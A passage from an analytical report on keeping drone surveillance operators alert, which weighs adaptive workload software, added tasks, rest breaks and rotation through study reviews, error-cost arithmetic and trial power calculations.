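Pilots also made about 36% fewer errors with the basic checklist than with adaptive guidance (p = 0.02). Wen and colleagues suggest the guidance may have made pilots complacent. Their abstract mentions faster completion, but the difference in time was not significant (p = 0.30). Preflight checks differ greatly from a four-hour watch, so the extra errors may not carry over to drone crews. Still, the result shows why designers should judge a loop by missed targets and mistakes as well as by whether brain signals move into a desired range.

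Other projects aim only to lower load. Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, propose an interface that would respond to the operator's workload. It can replace individual drones and tasks with a heatmap, so that the operator assigns groups of drones to groups of tasks. They tested the brain measurements on one person, one of the researchers, and had not yet connected them to the interface. Even if the finished system worked, it would not help a bored operator, and a simpler display could leave him with less to do.

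### When the estimate is wrong

If the software mistakes an attentive operator for an inattentive one, it interrupts his monitoring. If it makes the opposite mistake, it withholds help or removes an added task too soon, and he may miss what he is supposed to be watching for. The most dangerous mistake is to classify an overloaded operator as underloaded, because the software then adds work when he can least handle it.

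Brain measurements could plausibly lead to that last mistake. Wen and colleagues describe research in which activity at the front of the brain rose as memory load increased, then fell once the load exceeded a person's capacity. Low activity could therefore mean somebody has too little to do or too much. A loop with a single cut-off would treat both people the same. Checking how many tasks are waiting would help tell them apart.

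The added task can also distort the workload estimate. SAHRTA's workload measures include speech, so an operator who answered questions aloud could appear busier even if he was not looking at the house. Eye tracking would help, though it would not detect an operator who stared at the house without paying attention.

The share of added load that a closed loop misplaces also depends on how often the operator is inattentive. Suppose the software correctly classifies 80% of attentive minutes and 80% of inattentive ones. If an operator is inattentive for 20% of a four-hour watch, the software would add load during about 38 of his 48 inattentive minutes and 38 of his 192 attentive ones, so half of the added load would be misplaced. If he were inattentive half of the time, only a fifth would be misplaced. A closed loop therefore makes more sense for operators who are often inattentive.

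Nobody yet knows how accurate the software would be on a real watch. Hirshfield, Wickens and colleagues (2023) reviewed the use of fNIRS to trigger automation and found only a few studies suitable for judging it in complex, realistic tasks. In those studies, fNIRS was sensitive enough to distinguish levels of load. Abioye and colleagues say that the software needs calibrating for each user, and that movement and changes in lighting can distort the readings.

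The thresholds should depend on how serious a mistake would be. The software can add a question fairly readily if the operator can ignore it, but it should be much more cautious about handing over a drone, which it may not be able to take back quickly. Hussein and Abbass warn that people can struggle to catch up with a task that automation has been doing, which may cancel the benefit of adjusting their workload.

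### When a real emergency arrives

Added load creates a risk even if the software stops it as soon as something goes wrong. If an engine fails while an operator is answering a question, he has to drop the answer, look at the right drone and work out what has happened. An operator who has had nothing to do for an hour isn't interrupted in this way, but he may be slow to notice the failure or to realise how much effort it needs. The case for added load depends partly on which operator copes better.

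In *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues studied workload changes in 21 students supervising up to 16 simulated drones. The students' main task was to spot targets in the video feeds, but they also rerouted drones, fixed fuel leaks and answered messages. Low workload meant three to five active feeds, and high workload meant 13 to 16.

Each student completed four 15-minute sessions. Workload stayed low in one and high in another. In the third, it jumped from low to high after a minute. In the fourth, it was low for 20 seconds and then rose by one to three feeds every ten seconds. In both of these last two, workload stayed high for two minutes before dropping back, and the cycle ran five times.

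| Average accuracy across tasks | Constant workload | Gradual increases | Sudden increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| While workload was low | 85.8% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| While workload was high | 73.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% |

Devlin and colleagues conclude that changes in workload help people regulate their effort, and suggest repeatedly re-engaging drone operators with varied tasks. But every student did the constant sessions on the first day and the changing ones on the second. The students had only five minutes of training beforehand, so practice could explain much or all of the improvement. Devlin and colleagues checked whether the order of the two changing sessions mattered, but that check cannot separate the effect of practice from that of changing workload.

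Sudden increases led to slightly better target detection than gradual ones. This is weak evidence for adding load suddenly, because the build-up in the gradual session replaced part of each quiet period, which probably raised the average number of active feeds. But Hunt and colleagues saw accuracy fall when a swarm grew by eight or more drones at once. Introducing an added task gradually is a reasonable precaution, but the software should remove the task all at once when something goes wrong.

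The experiment is also weak evidence of how operators would handle an emergency after a quiet spell. In the sessions where load changed, the low-load periods lasted a minute at most, and students still had several feeds to watch and another task about every 20 seconds. They could also learn to expect the next increase.

Devlin and colleagues cite earlier studies of such transitions in which performance suffered, others in which it improved and others in which it did not change. They describe two possible explanations. One is resource depletion, in which a demanding period leaves people with less attention for whatever comes next, so an hour of added tasks could weaken an operator's response to a fault. The other is effort regulation, in which people cope well if they correctly judge how much effort the new situation needs, so occasional tasks might help by keeping the operator used to adjusting.

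A useful test would put a serious fault near the end of a long, quiet watch. The fault would occur during an added task for some operators, a few minutes after one ended for others, and after hours without one for the rest. Researchers would compare how quickly operators notice the fault and whether they handle it correctly, since an operator who reacts quickly may still choose the wrong drone. None of the closed-loop or workload-change experiments described here made this comparison. Until one does, the safest task to add is one the operator can drop by ignoring it.

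## Weighing engagement gains against added errors

Even if operators can drop an added task at any moment, they will sometimes be busy with it when a man comes to the door. A task that improves attention over most of a watch can therefore still cause some misses, and it may also lead operators to report more unarmed people. Before adding one, a designer should estimate both effects, decide how much each kind of error matters, and check whether a rest break would work better.

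### What to record

Adding tasks raises utilisation whether or not operators watch the feed more closely. Greater alertness is a better sign, but it doesn't guarantee better detection. Freeman's students had a higher engagement index when pictures came quickly but detected a smaller share of the targets. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that people felt more vigorous and less tired afterwards but did no better on cognitively demanding tasks.

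Operators' own opinions are also a poor guide. Durham, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *UAS Air Carrier Operations Survey*, questioned 173 people who worked in commercial drone operations or taught drone pilots. Most of those with more than ten years' experience thought fatigue became risky only after seven hours on duty. In Kelley and colleagues' simulation, accuracy at the low event rate had dropped by about 12 percentage points after half an hour. Both findings may be right, because fatigue and inattention are different. But an operator who feels fine can still miss targets.

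A trial should therefore record at least these five outcomes:

| Outcome | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Count unreported targets, separately for those that appeared during an added task | Whether the task hides targets while it lasts |
| False alarms | Count reports of harmless people and objects | Whether operators find more targets only because they report more of everything |
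| Response time | Time from a target's appearance to the report | Whether operators find targets too late to act |
| Errors in the added task | Count wrong answers, or late commands to an extra drone | Whether operators neglect one job to do the other |
| Performance when automation fails | Time until the operator notices, and whether the response is correct | Whether the measure leaves operators ready to take over |

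Response time is easy to overlook when a measure is meant to reduce misses. In *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, feedback meant to restore people's focus slowed their responses. Pilot data also suggested that telling people to focus just as their attention slipped could make them angry.

### No official minimum workload

The aviation and military guidance discussed here does not set an official minimum workload, so a designer cannot use it to avoid this work by showing that operators now meet one.

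NASA's *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* (2023) links low workload to high error rates, frustration, fatigue and poor awareness. But its requirement for spacecraft crews sets only upper limits. Crew members rate their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (task abandoned). Ratings must be 3 or less for normal tasks and 6 or less for unusual ones. A crew member with almost nothing to do could rate their workload 1, and the system would pass. In other design guidance, NASA tells designers to avoid both underload and overload.

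The military standard reproduced in SE Goldmine's *MIL STD- Human Engineering* similarly requires that workload not exceed what operators can handle. *The Underload Toolbox*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, offers techniques for reducing errors caused by low workload.

Hobbs and Shively, in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, come closest to addressing this problem. They list keeping pilots engaged through long periods of low workload as a challenge for control station designers, and add that pilots must be ready for workload to rise quickly. They don't propose a minimum workload. They also argue that guidelines should be based on evidence and suit many systems, and no figure for minimum workload yet meets either condition.

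The guidance therefore gives designers a reason to worry about underload, but no numerical workload target. Designers have to justify added work by its effect on errors.

### A ledger for one watch

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four real targets appear during a watch and the operator normally misses 20% of them. A designer adds spoken prompts that reduce misses by 30%. A prompt comes every five minutes and takes up 20 seconds, and the operator is half as likely to detect a target that appears during that time.

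| Entry | Calculation | Targets per watch |
|---|---|---|
| Misses without prompts | 4 × 20% | 0.80 |
| Misses prevented | 0.80 × 30% | 0.24 |
| Targets lost during prompts | 4 × 86% × 20/300 × 50% | 0.115 |
| Net gain | 0.24 − 0.115 | 0.125 |

Once the prompts have reduced misses from 20% to 14%, the operator detects 86% of targets. Interference during the prompts cancels almost half of this benefit, even though they fill less than 7% of the watch. On balance, the operator finds one extra target in every eight watches.

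A designer who takes the 30% from a published experiment should check when its targets appeared. Mishler and Chen kept their questions away from hazards, so the designer has to subtract the targets lost during questions from the gain. In St. John and Risser's experiment, some targets appeared during the digit tasks. If the overall reduction in misses already counts those targets, subtracting the loss again would understate the benefit.

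Now suppose the prompts also cause 0.5 extra false alarms per watch. Over eight watches, the operator finds one more target and raises four more false alarms. The measure is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than four times as much as a false alarm:

break-even ratio = extra false alarms / net targets gained = 0.5 / 0.125 = 4

The answer depends heavily on how long each prompt occupies the operator. In the next table, everything else stays the same:

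| Length of each prompt | Targets lost during prompts | Net gain | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.057 | 0.183 | 2.7 |
| 20 seconds | 0.115 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 0.172 | 0.068 | 7.4 |
| 40 seconds | 0.229 | 0.011 | Over 40 |
| 60 seconds | 0.344 | −0.104 | None, because misses rise |

The gain disappears at about 42 seconds. Beyond that, the prompts cause more misses than they prevent, so they can't be justified no matter how much weight we give a miss.

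A prompt is unlikely to last 42 seconds, but the distraction may continue after it ends. In *Fatigue-Related Effects in the Process of Task Interruption on Working Memory*, people did worse on the trials just after an interruption, especially when they were tired. Their performance over the whole task was not significantly worse, so they may have made up the loss later. But if a drone operator needed another 22 seconds to recover from a 20-second prompt, and detected only half as many targets as usual over those 42 seconds, the prompts would have no net benefit.

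Counting misses is a suitable way to weigh the gains against the errors when targets appear briefly. If a man stands in the yard for ten minutes, a 20-second prompt will probably delay the operator's report rather than prevent it, which increases response time but not misses.

### What each error costs

On a surveillance job such as logging visitors to a house, an analyst might need five minutes to check the video after a false alarm. If missing a visitor means that the crew has to repeat a four-hour watch, a miss takes up 48 times as much working time. The prompts in the example would then be well worth using.

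A false alarm before a weapons release could get an unarmed man killed. How much harm false alarms do depends largely on how often somebody catches the mistake in time. Suppose the people responsible consider a wrongful strike ten times as bad as missing a gunman, and that false alarms do no other harm. If q is the share of false alarms that lead to a strike, the extra harm per watch, measured in misses, is 0.5 × q × 10. This is less than the gain of 0.125 only if q is below 2.5%, so later checks would have to stop more than 39 out of every 40 false alarms.

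A miss can also be deadly if the gunman goes on to attack friendly troops, so weapons release is not always a reason for caution about reporting. Weapons release makes both errors more serious, and the right ratio may change between missions. The commander who answers for the consequences should set the ratio before seeing the trial results. Otherwise, people who like the measure can choose a ratio that makes it look worthwhile.

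The increase in false alarms is probably the hardest number to estimate. For example, more of the participants with fictional aircraft reported anomalies that weren't real, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. If the prompts in the ledger added only 0.1 false alarms per watch, the break-even ratio would fall from 4 to 0.8. A trial has to count false alarms to show whether such a measure is worthwhile.

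### Rest breaks and rotation

An added task should also do better than giving the operator a rest. In the first of Helton and Russell's two experiments on interruptions, 266 students looked for ovals in certain positions. After an interruption of under two minutes, responses slowed by 18 milliseconds among those who had rested, by 33 among those who had switched to looking for a rare letter, and by 70 among those who had kept watching ovals. Only the rested students became better at telling targets from non-targets.

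Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, compared the same three options and reported benefits from both rest and a demanding intervening task. The case for interrupting a watch is therefore stronger than the case for choosing rest over a different task.

In the interim results from Aghaei and colleagues, a rest significantly helped only the listeners. *Sustained Attention in Auditory and Visual Monitoring Tasks* (2015) appears to give the final results of the same experiment, with 150 participants instead of 98. In these results, a rest restored detection and reduced workload for both listeners and watchers, but the vibrations still had no benefit.

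The effect of a break may not last long. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work, but cites two studies in which attention improved only for the first half-hour after the break. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people responded faster just after a 15-minute rest, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session.

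Suppose a break also reduces misses by 30%, but only for half an hour. One break in the middle of a four-hour watch would prevent about 0.03 misses, compared with 0.24 for the prompts before subtracting the errors they add. Breaks every half-hour would prevent about 0.21, but the crew would need seven of them, with someone covering each one.

*Comparison of controller attention decrease during different break patterns in night shifts* found no benefit from breaks. Controllers who worked five hours without a break did no worse on an attention test than those on two other schedules. The researchers studied normal night shifts, which makes the result more realistic, but they could not control everything that might have affected it. They suggest that future work consider what controllers do during breaks.

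Rotation gives each operator a longer rest by handing the watch to somebody else. Hobbs and Shively note that control can pass between pilots at one console, between consoles, or between separate control stations. The new operator may be fresh but still has to learn the current situation. Nearly half of the errors in the air traffic study cited by Thompson and colleagues came within 30 minutes of a controller taking over, which could also be when a rest helps most. That figure alone does not show that handovers are dangerous, because if controllers worked for an hour at a time, about half of their errors would fall in the first 30 minutes by chance.

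Direct evidence from drone crews is thin. A US Air Force survey of more than 800 drone pilots and sensor operators, conducted between 2009 and 2011 and described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, measured stress, not missed targets. The researchers recommended better work-rest cycles and shift rotations. But crews attributed their stress to long hours, frequent shift changes and low staffing as well as to prolonged watching, so a rotation that adds shift changes could increase stress. On the civilian side, Durham and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had not extensively studied duty time and fatigue in drone operations, and that US regulators were still working on duty and rest requirements.

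### A trial that could settle the question

An adequate trial would compare the added task with no intervention, short rest breaks and, if there are enough operators, rotation. Rees, Wiggins and colleagues used a similar design for simulated train control in *The impact of breaks on sustained attention*, testing five kinds of break against a group that had none.

The control condition should resemble the crew's normal routine. Wohleber et al. point out that people in monitoring jobs often get breaks, which is one reason to doubt that laboratory results apply to them. If a crew normally gets up every hour, a trial that keeps everyone seated for four hours could make them less engaged than usual and so exaggerate the benefit of the added task.

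Participants should be trained operators doing a realistic task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved as they went on, unlike people in typical laboratory vigilance tasks. The paper suggests this was because the specialists cared about the outcome and could look at each image for as long as they liked. Drone operators may care just as much, but they can't control how long a target stays in view. The trial should therefore use targets that appear only briefly, including some during the added task.

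Each watch should last as long as a real one, because a new task may lose its effect after an hour. Targets should be about as rare as on a real mission, since adding more would make operators more willing to report them. If the same operators try every condition, researchers should vary the order so that practice does not favour any one condition.

When targets are rare, a trial needs many watches to measure performance reliably. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* notes that vigilance tasks are less reliable measures of performance than faster tests because they produce few responses. If a watch has only four targets, spotting one by luck raises an operator's score by 25 percentage points.

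The researchers would need about 610 targets in each condition, or 153 watches with four targets each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in misses from 20% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty-one operators could provide these by doing five watches each in every condition. This assumes that chance is the only source of variation, so a real trial would need more targets.

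That would be enough to measure the benefit outside the prompts. Detecting the smaller net benefit in the ledger, a fall in the miss rate from 20% to about 17%, would take roughly 2,400 targets per condition, or 600 watches. Few designers could run a study that large. It would be more practical to measure the benefit outside the prompts and the loss during them separately, then combine the two in the ledger. Few targets would appear during prompts by chance, so the researchers would have to add extra ones there in separate sessions.

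Existing trials are far smaller. In Kelley and colleagues' test of a secondary task, two of the three groups had only five soldiers each, and the third had ten. A comparison of two groups of five has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two standard deviations, which would put the average operator in one group ahead of about 98% of those in the other. Comparing a group of five with the group of ten lowers the detectable difference only to about 1.7 standard deviations.

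A measure could be very useful with a much smaller effect. If it improved performance by half a standard deviation, a trial with five people per group would find no significant effect about 89% of the time. That figure would be 95% if the measure did nothing, so a null result from such a small trial is very weak evidence against a benefit of that size. With 64 people per group, a trial would miss the same effect only 20% of the time, so a null result would be fairly strong evidence against it.

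Small trials can also mislead when they find a significant benefit. With five people per group, a difference has to reach about 1.5 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true benefit were half a standard deviation, any trial that detected it would overstate it about threefold or more. A designer who weighed that inflated estimate against the added errors could approve prompts that cause more misses than they prevent.

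Researchers with only a few operators should therefore report the range of effects that their data allow, not just whether the result was significant. For two groups of five, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.5 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. Even if the observed difference is zero, the intervention could be very helpful or very harmful.
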